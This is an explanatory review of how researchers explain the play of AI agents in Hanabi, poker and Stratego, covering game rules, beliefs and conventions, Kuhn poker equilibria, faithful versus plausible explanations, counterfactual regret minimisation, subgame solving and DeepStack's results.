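# Explaining agents that play Hanabi, poker and Stratego

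## The three games and what an explanation of play must cover

Hanabi, poker and Stratego are games of imperfect information, in which at least one player lacks information that another player has. Hanabi players cannot see their own cards, poker players cannot see their opponents' cards, and a Stratego player faces forty enemy pieces without knowing which is which. In chess and Go, by contrast, both players see the whole board. AI researchers use the three games to study whether a computer program can infer what it cannot see, and whether it can pass information to a partner or keep it from an opponent. Many of these programs, called agents, learn by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward over a very large number of games. Training usually produces a neural network, a large set of numbers from which no reader can tell why the agent makes a given move. Researchers in explainable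 reinforcement learning try to explain why agents make the moves they do.

### The rules

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outward, so only the partner can see them. Together the players try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint names a colour or a rank, points out every matching card in the partner's hand, and uses one of eight shared hint tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. A played card joins its stack if it is the next one due. Otherwise, the team loses the card and one of three lives.

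The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has taken one last turn after the deck runs out. The team scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules a team that loses all three lives scores zero, though much of the early research counted the cards played up to that point. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the opening tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That is too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they want to play.

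In Texas hold'em, the form of poker that most of this research uses, the dealer gives each player two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the hand and any money already in the pot), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). If everyone else folds, the last player takes the pot without showing any cards. Otherwise the remaining players show their cards, and the player who can make the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared cards wins. Limit hold'em fixes the size of each bet. Heads-up no-limit hold'em has two players, who choose how much to bet.

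Stratego is a two-player board game on a ten-by-ten grid with two lakes that no piece can enter. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four nearest rows. The players then take turns moving one piece, normally by one square, although a Scout can cross any number of free squares in a straight line. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals both pieces to both players. The lower-ranking piece leaves the board, or both do if their ranks are equal. The Spy is the weakest movable piece, but it defeats the strongest, the 10, when it attacks. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move.

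### How the games differ

| | Hanabi (two players) | Heads-up hold'em | Stratego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Common | Opposed | Opposed |
| What a player cannot see | Their own five cards | The opponent's two cards | The types of the opponent's 40 pieces |
| Possibilities | Under 10 million hands | 1,326 starting hands | Over 10^33 arrangements |
| Channel | Hints, plays, discards | Bets, calls, folds | Movement of pieces |

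The hold'em figure is the number of ways to choose two cards from 52. Only 169 of those hands are strategically distinct before the flop, since no suit outranks another. The Hanabi figure is an upper bound of 25^5, or about 9.8 million, because each of the five cards has 25 possible identities. For Stratego, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible piece configurations at more than 10^33. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives 10^66, the square of 10^33, which is consistent with counting both sides' arrangements together.

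An agent's estimate of a hold'em opponent's hand fits in a table with 1,326 entries. The equivalent table for Stratego would be too large to print or read, so an explanation of what a Stratego agent infers has to be a summary, such as the chance that one particular piece is a Scout.

Hanabi players share a goal, so a player gains when the partner reads an action correctly, whereas poker and Stratego players have opposed goals and are worse off when their actions are easy to read. The goal also changes how much an explanation must include about the other player. As Bard and colleagues point out, an agent in a two-player game with opposed goals can guarantee itself a certain worst-case result whatever the opponent does. In Hanabi the value of an agent's play depends on how its partner plays, so a complete explanation must include the partner.

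The three channels also differ in how much the rules guarantee. A Hanabi hint is always true, and a hint that identifies the red cards also tells the partner that the others are not red. A Stratego piece that crosses three squares in one move must be a Scout. A poker bet guarantees nothing about the player's cards, because the rules let players bet with any hand.

### Policy, belief, self-play and convention

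A policy, also called a strategy in games, is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For example, a hold'em policy might be to fold a given hand against a given bet with probability 0.7, call with probability 0.2 and raise with probability 0.1.

A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden cards or pieces, given what the player has observed. *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research*, by Billings, Papp and colleagues, gives an example from hold'em. If the flop is a 3, a 4 and a jack, an opponent with a jack and a 4 has a strong hand. But many players would have folded a jack and a 4 before the flop, so an opponent who is still in the game is less likely to have them than a simple count of the remaining cards suggests. Poker players call a belief about someone's possible hands a range. They need it to judge whether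 a bet is worth matching. With a 20% chance of holding the best hand on the river, a player who calls $20 to win a pot of $100 gains $4 on average, but loses $4 on average if the pot is $60.

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. One Hanabi agent made 20 billion moves this way. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, the post that announced DeepMind and Google Brain's public Hanabi software, equates this to about 166 million hours of human play at 30 seconds a move.

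A convention is a shared regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal content. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis. For example, early in a Hanabi game, a player might point to one of their partner's cards and say "red". The literal content of this hint is that the card is red and the partner's other cards are not. But the player would have little reason to give the hint unless the partner could play the card now, so the partner may conclude that it is the red 1. If both players rely on this inference, they have a convention.

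### Why researchers chose these games

The case for poker took shape after the 1997 match between the world chess champion Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, a machine that examined 200 million positions a second. Billings and colleagues concluded that brute-force search worked well in chess and checkers, and looked for a game in which it was not enough. They found that poker shares six features with decisions such as financial trading and business negotiation: imperfect knowledge, several competing agents, risk management, the modelling of other agents, deception and unreliable information. *The challenge of poker* (Billings, Davidson and colleagues, 2002) repeats the comparison with real-world decisions. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) quotes John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, who held that real life consists of bluffing and of guessing what the other person expects.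 Perolat and colleagues quote the same remark in their case for Stratego.

Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi because the earlier successes had come in games of pure competition. Their argument depends on theory of mind, which is reasoning about what another player believes, knows or intends. They observe that beginners already point out playable cards in their first game, and confidently play cards they can only partly identify, because they assume their partner had a purpose. The proposal contains two challenges. One is to learn a good joint policy through self-play, where the designers control every player. The other is to play well with unfamiliar partners after only a few games together, which people do routinely.

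For Stratego, the reason Perolat and colleagues give is scale. They estimate its game tree at 10^535 states, compared with 10^164 for no-limit hold'em. Games often last hundreds of moves, with no obvious link between a single move and the result. Unlike poker, Stratego does not break down into small problems that a program can solve separately. They also distinguish Stratego from fast video games such as StarCraft because it requires slow, deliberate decisions.

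The games resemble trading or negotiation less closely than these arguments imply, since a market has no complete rulebook. Sokota and colleagues are more careful, claiming practical use for problems where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

### What a formal game offers an explainer

Most of those reasons concern how hard the games are to play. Other features make the play easier to explain, and the first is that the rules are complete. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) shows that in Hanabi a computer can use the hints and the visible cards to calculate the exact probability that a play will fail, without guessing what the partner meant. Researchers can then investigate any difference between that probability and how often such plays actually fail.

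The computer running the game also records the hidden information, such as a folded poker hand that opponents may never see. Sokota and colleagues train a network to predict hidden Stratego pieces, using the true pieces from self-play as the correct answers. An explainer can check a belief against the recorded information in the same way.

Finally, researchers can rerun games under controlled conditions. Fukushima and Puphal had Hanabi agents play 1,000 decks, then replayed the same decks while blocking one kind of play, and compared the scores deck by deck. Such experiments are quick, because a turn in the public Hanabi software takes around 0.1 milliseconds. Experiments with people are harder. Bard and colleagues note that human players tire, often abandon online games once a perfect score is out of reach, and pick up clues from a partner's eyes or hesitation that the game record does not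 contain.

### Four things to explain

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they set out to explain the agent's policy, a particular sequence of play, or a single action. Many researchers use a coarser division between global explanations of overall behaviour and local explanations of one decision, and *TREX* (2026) does the same. Hidden information adds two more things to explain, the agent's belief and the meaning of a signal, which these schemes do not list separately.

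A poker agent might make a large bet on the river with a weak hand. An explanation of its whole strategy would give the rates at which it bets weak and strong hands in such positions. An explanation of the single move would account for this bet, given the agent's two cards and the five on the table. An explanation of the agent's belief would give the probabilities it assigns to the opponent's possible hands. An explanation of the signal's meaning would give what an opponent who knows the strategy can infer from the bet, perhaps that the agent is bluffing one time in three.

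A good explanation of one of these may not explain the others. We can know the exact percentages in a strategy without knowing the reasons for them. An agent can also play well without a component that represents its beliefs. The Stratego agent of Perolat and colleagues has no explicit model of the opponent's hidden pieces, so a claim that it "thought the piece was a Spy" would need separate evidence from inside the network. The agent of Sokota and colleagues has a dedicated belief network whose probabilities we can inspect.

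Explaining a signal requires evidence about both the sender and the receiver. Fukushima and colleagues cite a distinction by Lowe and colleagues between positive signalling, in which a message depends on what the sender has seen or does, and positive listening, in which the message changes what the receiver does. If a Hanabi agent chooses its hints carefully and its partner ignores them, the hints carry information, but the two agents share no convention.

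### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the agent. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the decision. Researchers had often treated the two as the same thing. If a poker agent folds to a raise, any poker player would accept the explanation that the raise pointed to a strong hand. But if the agent folds those two cards to every bet, regardless of the earlier betting, that explanation is plausible and unfaithful.

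Asking people to rate explanations therefore doesn't measure whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation can help people get better results without being faithful. They imagine a language system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust it and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

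Direct tests of faithfulness each depend on an assumption. One test removes the information that an explanation identifies as important and checks whether the decision changes. It assumes that pieces of information contribute independently, which is doubtful in poker, where the ace of hearts is worth far more with three hearts on the table. Another test compares two models that make the same decisions, and a method of explanation fails if it gives different reasons for each. This assumes that identical decisions come from identical reasoning, but two Hanabi agents could easily make the same decisions when one follows a fixed rule and the other simulates how the game might continue. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the validity of these assumptions open. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and in which situations, since any simplification will fail somewhere. *Enhancing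 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different tests can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

The distinction is pressing for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they can give a fluent reason for any move, so their explanations are plausible by default. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this ability to training on enormous amounts of human writing, which rewards answers that resemble human ones.

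### Readable by design or explained afterwards

Some agents have a policy that a person can read directly, written as rules, a decision tree, an equation or a short program. Researchers call this intrinsic explanation. Post-hoc explanation applies a separate method to a finished agent, usually a neural network.

Hanabi has agents of both kinds, and a readable policy does not always produce readable play. HatBot, a hand-written program that Bard and colleagues describe, works out a recommended action for every other player, adds the numbers assigned to those actions using modular arithmetic (which wraps around like the hours on a clock), and converts the total into a hint. A programmer can follow every step, and people could learn the system, but a player who hasn't learned it has no natural way to guess that "blue" means "play your second card".

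Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" need to be verified. Researchers described attention, the part of a language network that weights some words more than others, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasoning. Written rules are a more reliable explanation as long as the rules themselves choose the moves. A decision tree that imitates a neural network is a separate model, and it can match most of the network's moves while choosing them by a different process.

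Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for explaining networks after training. They say that designs meant to be readable scale poorly to several interacting agents, often reduce performance, and miss behaviour that arises only from the interaction. They concede that post-hoc methods can create illusions of understanding and often have little predictive power, and that researchers have no true explanations to check the results against. Game logs only partly solve this last problem, because they contain the hidden cards but not the agent's reasons. Claims about reasons therefore have to rest on experiments such as Fukushima and Puphal's blocked plays.

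## Why the visible position does not explain a move

In chess, an analyst can explain a move from the board and the ways the game might continue. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that the value of a chess position does not depend on what the players would have done in a different one. In Hanabi, poker and Stratego it does, because a player's action is evidence about what that player can see, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the same player would have done with other cards or pieces.

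### Information sets, mixed strategies and equilibrium

An information set contains every game state consistent with what a player has seen. At the start of a heads-up hold'em hand, a player sees two cards, and the opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs from the other 50. Those 1,225 states form one information set, and the player must use the same probabilities for folding, calling and raising in all of them. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) defines the value of an information set as the average value of its states, weighted by the player's belief that each is the true one.

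A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities. People tend to look for the single best action instead. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes human games and commentary a poor guide to strong poker.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Let u(s, t) be a player's average result when they play strategy s and the others play t. The strategies s\* and t\* form an equilibrium if u(s\*, t\*) ≥ u(s, t\*) for every alternative s, and the same condition holds for each of the other players.

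### How an action changes a belief

Suppose a player sees an opponent act and wants to know how likely a particular hand h now is. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(h | action) = P(action | h) × P(h) / P(action)

Here P(h) is the player's belief, before the action, that the opponent holds hand h, and P(action | h) is the probability that the opponent, following their strategy, takes this action with hand h. P(action) is the total probability of the action, which the player finds by adding up P(action | h) × P(h) over every hand the opponent could hold. Because this total includes the other hands, a large bet is strong evidence of a pair of aces only if the opponent would seldom bet so much with anything else.

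The rule requires the opponent's strategy, which a player rarely knows. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes a poker program built on the assumption that all players know each other's strategies, and acknowledges that this assumption fails against a human opponent. If a program reports a 25% chance that its opponent is bluffing, the accuracy of that figure depends on how closely the strategy it assumes matches the opponent's actual one.

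Even an option that a player turned down can affect the best reply. Brown and Sandholm show this with a coin that only the first player sees. The first player can sell the coin, which brings in $0.50 on average if it landed heads and costs $0.50 if it landed tails. If the first player keeps it, the second player guesses how it landed. The first player loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

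The second player's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. The first player then does equally well on average by selling or refusing to sell, whichever way the coin landed, and so cannot profit from the choice. If selling instead gained the first player $0.50 when the coin landed tails and lost $0.50 when it landed heads, the second player would have the same two guesses, with the same payoffs, but should guess heads 75% of the time. An explanation of the guess therefore has to include what the first player would have gained or lost by selling, even though no sale took place.

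### Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to a game he could solve completely by hand. In the usual version, the deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and receives one card. The first player checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can also check or bet, and if they bet, the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

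In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn first described strategies as complete plans, each fixing a player's action for every card and every situation. The first player has 27 such plans and the second has 64. Kuhn found twelve basic ways for the first player to mix these plans optimally, but the list shows little about how to play. When he described the same strategies decision by decision, they reduced to a single family with one adjustable number, called *a* in the table below.

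| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens | Bets with probability a | Checks | Bets with probability 3a |
| First player checked and faces a bet | Folds | Calls with probability a + 1/3 | Calls |
| Second player acts after a check | Bets with probability 1/3 | Checks | Bets |
| Second player faces a bet | Folds | Calls with probability 1/3 | Calls |

The number *a* can be anything from 0 to 1/3, and the first player always loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, as *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) also confirms. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which tests a program that learns to exploit weak opponents, sets *a* to 1/3 for its reference player, but nothing in the rules makes that value better than the others. If an agent settles on 0.2 instead of 0.1, the reason must come from its training.

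Suppose the second player holds the queen and sees a bet. Before the bet, the first player was equally likely to have the jack or the king. The first player bets the jack with probability a and the king with probability 3a, so for any a above 0, by Bayes' rule the probability of the jack is a / (a + 3a), or 1/4. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips the rest of the time, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip, the ante, so the second player has no reason to prefer either action.

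The first player faces a similar choice with a jack. If the first player bets, an opponent with the king always calls, and the first player loses two chips. An opponent with the queen folds two times in three, which wins the first player one chip, and calls one time in three, which loses two, so the bet breaks even on average. The opponent is equally likely to hold either card, so betting the jack loses one chip on average. Checking also loses one chip, the ante, either at the showdown against a queen or by folding when an opponent with the king bets.

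The same arithmetic gives the value of each opening action with each card:

| First player's card | Value of betting | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| King | 7/6 | 7/6 |

These values explain why the first player never bets the queen, because the jack would fold and the king would call, so the bet would win no more than the ante and lose twice as much. But they cannot explain the bluff with the jack. Wang and colleagues explain that if an equilibrium strategy uses two actions in the same information set, they must have equal value, because otherwise the player would gain by choosing the better one more often. A difference in value therefore cannot explain any decision that an equilibrium strategy leaves to chance.

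How often the first player bluffs does have an explanation. When a = 1/3, the first player always bets the king and bets the jack one time in three. If the first player stopped bluffing, an opponent who noticed could fold the queen to every bet. Betting the king would then win only one chip, and the first player's average loss would double to 1/9 of a chip per hand. If the first player bluffed with every jack, the opponent could call with every queen, and the loss would rise to 5/18. One bluff in three is the only rate at which the opponent gains nothing by calling more or less often.

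An opponent who never adapted would not punish either mistake. The first player would still lose 1/18 of a chip per hand however often they bluffed, so bluffing at the correct rate helps only against opponents who can respond to the strategy as a whole.

Sokota and colleagues treat such links as a general feature of imperfect information, in which making one decision more often raises the value of some other decisions and lowers the value of others. In Kuhn poker, betting the jack more often encourages an opponent with the queen to call, which makes betting the king more profitable. The links also connect different stages of the hand, since how often the first player should call with the queen after checking depends on what they would have done with the king. At a = 0, the first player always checks the king, so an opponent who bluffs after a check may be facing it, and the first player needs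 to call with the queen only a third of the time to make bluffing unprofitable. At a = 1/3, the first player never checks the king and must call with the queen two-thirds of the time.

*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) describes these equilibria as containing some deceptive behaviour. This is a reasonable description, although the second player does not have a false belief. A second player who holds the queen and knows the first player's strategy correctly believes that one bet in four comes from a jack, but cannot profit from knowing this.

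### Revealing to a partner and concealing from an opponent

In Hanabi, the partner should learn as much as possible from each action. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent designed for this. On each turn, the agent selects a plan that names one action for each hand it might see its partner holding. Both players know the plan, so when the partner sees the action, they can rule out every hand for which the plan names a different action. In Bayes' rule, P(action | h), the probability of the action given hand h, is therefore always 1 or 0.

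The partner's new belief depends on the entire plan, including the actions it assigns to hands that the partner does not have. Foerster and colleagues report that beliefs formed this way contained 40% less uncertainty about the cards than beliefs based only on the literal content of hints. Choosing actions at random would undo some of this gain, because a hint that might come from many different hands rules out fewer of them. But agents need some randomness during training to discover new ways of playing. Foerster and colleagues therefore select the plan at random using a seed that both players share, so the partner still knows the plan.

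Bard and colleagues describe a case in which the hint a teammate did not give also matters. One player holds a red 1, which is playable, and a yellow 1, which is not. A teammate could point out both 1s but says "red". The player takes the red card to be playable and may also infer that another card is an unplayable 1, because otherwise the teammate could have named the rank.

In poker, unlike in Hanabi, players try to hide information from each other, and Wang and colleagues describe mixing as a way to control how much information an action leaks. Kuhn poker shows that a player needs to conceal only information the opponent could use. In its equilibrium strategies, the first player bets a jack with probability a, bets a king with probability 3a, and always checks a queen. At a = 0, the first player always checks, so the check reveals nothing. At a = 1/3, the first player always bets a king,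 so an opponent with the queen can infer from a check that the first player has the jack. The two strategies have the same expected value, because a player who checks a jack loses the ante whether or not the opponent has identified the card.

If a Stratego player attacked only with high-ranking pieces, the opponent would learn to retreat from every attacker, so the player would have to attack with weak pieces too. Sokota and colleagues say that strong Stratego play requires substantial randomisation, and that competent players therefore beat the best players more often than in chess.

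An explanation of a Hanabi hint should therefore identify the hands the hint rules out, and an explanation of a bluff should identify the strong hands with which the player would have made the same bet.

### Three common explanations of the bluff

Suppose that an agent plays Kuhn poker with a = 1/3, receives the jack and bets. A user asks why.

Both available actions here have a value of minus 1, so the common method of comparing action values doesn't explain the choice between them. Programs only approximate an equilibrium, so their computed values may differ slightly for two actions that should tie. The solver used by Wang and colleagues comes within 0.3% of the pot of an exact equilibrium, and a difference of that size could be error.

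Brown and colleagues describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. At equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper 40% of the time each, and scissors 20% of the time. All three choices then have an expected value of zero, so nobody could work out the percentages from the values.

A better comparison specifies the assumed opponent. Against an opponent who folds every queen, betting the jack is worth minus 1/2, and "it chose the more valuable action" is a true explanation. Against an equilibrium opponent, the explanation should show what happens when the agent changes how often it bluffs and the opponent adapts.

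For Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and conquest, *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) presents the expected result of an action for every player, together with the other players' most likely replies. For a bluff with the jack, the worst card, it would show that a king calls and a queen usually folds, which helps explain how the bluff can do as well as a check. But the simulations hold the other players' strategies fixed, so they cannot show why bluffing more often would fail.

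Another common way to explain a move is to highlight the features that influenced it. When the first player opens, the visible position is two antes and no bets, whichever card the player holds. It is therefore the same for a bluff as for a bet with the king, and the only feature left to highlight is the player's own card.

*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (Fujii, 2023) measures how far each feature moves the probability of an action away from its average. In Kuhn poker, the agent bets with probability 4/9 on average across the three cards, and 1/3 with the jack. The method would therefore count the jack as a reason against betting, worth 11 percentage points. This is accurate, but it does not explain why the agent sometimes bets with the jack and never with the queen, a better card. Fujii accepts that feature importance can only show which features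 an agent treats as important. Orner and colleagues found such explanations hard to interpret in their preliminary work on Diplomacy, and object that the explanations leave out the interaction between players. In the Kuhn poker example, the missing information is how often the agent bets with each of the other cards.

The remaining approach changes one input and checks whether the move changes. If the agent holds a queen instead of the jack, it no longer bets, but with a king it still does. Replacing the opponent's queen with a king cannot affect the opening move, because the agent cannot see that card, but it does affect whether the bluff can succeed.

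This test can mislead even when the input stays the same. The agent checks with the jack two times in three, so if it receives the jack again, it may make a different move just by chance. The test should therefore compare move probabilities instead of single moves. The choice of hands to compare also matters. Wang and colleagues look for "shadow hands", which share the visible position with the hand in question but are played clearly differently by the solver. Comparing the two shows where a hand's role in the strategy changes.

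Swapping cards does not change the strategy, and the agent's bluffs with the jack depend on its bets with the king. To test that dependence, an explainer can change the game and solve it again, as Kuhn did by varying the size of the bet. When the bet is between one and two times the ante, the first player never bluffs. When it is exactly twice the ante, neither player bluffs. The cards are the same in every version, so the jack alone cannot explain the bluff.

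### Explaining every hand at once

All three repairs bring in hands that the player does not hold. Brown and colleagues make this explicit by describing a version of poker in which the players cannot see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player's decision is to announce the probability of each action for every hand they might have. The referee then draws an action using the probabilities for the hand they do have, and everyone updates their beliefs with Bayes' rule. This game is strategically identical to ordinary poker if the players in the ordinary game know each other's strategies.

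For the agent with the jack, the announcement contains three betting probabilities: 1/3 for the jack, 0 for the queen and 1 for the king. An explanation can give a reason for each. The agent bets with the king because an opponent with the queen will sometimes call. It checks with the queen because an opponent with the jack would fold to a bet and an opponent with the king would call. It bets with the jack a third as often as with the king because, at that ratio, an opponent with the queen gains nothing by always calling or always folding. A reader can check each reason with the arithmetic above.

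Larger games make the announcement much longer. With a single private card from a 52-card deck and three possible actions, it contains 156 probabilities. With the 1,326 starting hands of hold'em and the same three actions, it contains 3,978, and an explainer has to group the hands to make it readable. This grouping requires care because a strategy may treat similar hands very differently. As Wang and colleagues observe, a solver's table gives the frequency and value of each action but no rule that explains why two similar hands are played differently.

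## How poker programs reason over every possible hand

A poker strategy has to set a probability for each action with every hand a player might hold, as in the three-card Kuhn poker example. Hold'em programs calculate these probabilities with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The strongest programs then recalculate part of the strategy during play.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

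Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced CFR. A program plays both sides of the game against itself over many rounds of calculation, called iterations. On the first iteration it chooses every action with equal probability. On each iteration, it takes these steps at every information set:

1. It calculates the counterfactual value of each action. This is the player's average result if they play to reach this information set and then take that action, while the opponent follows their current strategy.
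2. It subtracts the average value of the player's current mix of actions. It then multiplies the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would let the player reach this information set. The result is the regret for that action.
3. It adds the regret to a running total for the action.
4. It sets the probabilities for the next iteration by regret matching, which favours the actions with the highest totals.

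If R⁺(a) is the total regret for action a, with negative totals counted as zero, the regret-matching formula is:

P(a) = R⁺(a) / (sum of R⁺(b) over all available actions b)

If no action has a positive total, the program gives them all equal probability.

Suppose the totals are 6 for calling, 3 for raising and −2 for folding. The positive totals add up to 9, so the program calls with probability 2/3, raises with probability 1/3 and never folds. Suppose that on the next iteration calling is worth 0 chips, raising 6 and folding −6. The current mix is worth 2 chips, so calling does worse by 2, raising does better by 4 and folding does worse by 8. If the cards and the opponent allow this situation half the time, the program adds −1, 2 and −4 to the totals. The totals become 5, 5 and −6, so the program now calls and raises equally often.

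The strategy can keep changing from one iteration to the next. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player favours rock, the other shifts towards paper, and the first then shifts towards scissors. CFR therefore returns the average strategy over all iterations, giving more weight to iterations in which the player was more likely to reach the information set. In a two-player game with opposed goals, if each player's average regret for the whole game is below some small number ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by abandoning the average strategy. Zinkevich and colleagues proved an upper limit on this regret that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the limit takes four times as many iterations.

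### Shrinking the game

CFR keeps a running total for every action in every information set, and heads-up limit hold'em has about 3 × 10^14 information sets. Zinkevich and colleagues reduced that number to 57 million by sorting the cards into ten groups on each betting round and treating each group as one hand. They sorted by the chance of winning, with a higher score for hands that could become either very strong or very weak.

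After two billion iterations, the strategy had an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to its strongest possible opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. This figure applies only within the simplified game, and an opponent who distinguishes hands that the program groups together could win more.

A faster version of CFR came close to solving the full game of heads-up limit hold'em in 2015. The no-limit game has about 10^161 decision points, which Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, note is too many for a program to work through even once. Early no-limit programs therefore simplified both the cards and the bet sizes. Moravčík and colleagues tested four of these programs for weaknesses and report that each could be beaten by more than three big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger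 of the two forced bets that start a hand). A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

The simplification also affects how to explain a program's play. If a program groups a king-high flush with a queen-high flush, it plays them identically because they are in the same group. A poker argument for playing them alike might be sound, but it would not explain why the program does so.

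### Solving the rest of a hand

A program can make fewer simplifications if it calculates part of its strategy during play, once some bets and shared cards are known. It starts with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. When play reaches a certain point, the program calculates a more detailed strategy for the subgame, which is everything that could still follow. This is a form of test-time search, in which a program does extra computation during a game to simulate continuations before choosing a move.

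A program can work out each player's range by applying Bayes' rule to the actions so far. It then runs CFR on the subgame as if it were a new game, with the hands dealt according to those ranges. But the ranges are accurate only if the opponent has followed the assumed strategy.

The coin game from the previous section, in which the first player sells or keeps a coin and the second player guesses how a kept coin landed, shows the danger of solving one stage of a game on its own. Brown and Sandholm consider a blueprint in which the first player keeps the coin three-quarters of the time when it lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. A kept coin is then heads 60% of the time, so a second player who solves only the guessing stage will always guess heads. The first player can then sell the coin for $0.50 whenever it lands heads and keep it to win $1 whenever it lands tails, for an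 average of $0.75. A second player who guessed optimally would have held the first player to zero.

In safe subgame solving, the imaginary opponent sees their hand before the subgame starts and can either play on or accept a fixed payoff, equal to what that hand could earn against the blueprint. In the coin example, the fixed payoffs are zero for heads and $0.50 for tails. If the new strategy always guessed heads, an opponent with tails would refuse the $0.50 and play on for $1. The solver therefore has to find a strategy that gives the opponent no more than the fixed payoff, whether the coin lands heads or tails.

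Brown and Sandholm compared the methods in three small versions of poker. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and lower is better.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did best in the small two-round game, but it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable in the large one. Safe solving improved on the blueprint every time.

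### From DeepStack to ReBeL

Researchers developed these ideas in four programs between 2016 and 2020. The programs' results against professionals are below, again in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider a margin of 50 sizable.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 | More than 20 standard deviations from zero |
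| Libratus | Four specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | ±39 |
| Pluribus, one copy | Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | ±25 |
| Pluribus, five copies | One professional at a time, two in all | 10,000 | 32 | ±15 |
| ReBeL | Dong Kim | 7,500 | 165 | ±69 |

Each ± figure is one standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimated margin. The programs can't be ranked by these margins, because the opponents and the number of players differed.

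**DeepStack** solves a new subgame each time it has to act and uses the resulting strategy for only that action. It looks a limited distance ahead instead of calculating to the end of the hand, then uses a neural network to estimate the value of every hand each player could hold. The network's inputs are the pot size, the shared cards and both players' ranges. Moravčík and colleagues trained it on millions of randomly generated poker situations. With only a few bet sizes allowed, each calculation took less than five seconds on one graphics card.

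Between actions, DeepStack stores its own range and a list of values for the opponent's possible hands. An opponent's bet changes neither. DeepStack does not store a range for the opponent. That range exists only inside each calculation, where it changes from one iteration to the next. When DeepStack folds to a raise, it is therefore not because the raise changed a stored estimate of the opponent's cards, though a poker player might plausibly explain the fold that way.

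The margin of 486 was calculated with AIVAT, a statistical technique that removes some of the luck from the results; the raw margin was 492. Only 11 of the 33 professionals completed the 3,000 hands requested. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin, but its lead of 70 over the eleventh was not significant. Brown and Sandholm object that these professionals did not specialise in heads-up no-limit hold'em, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs.

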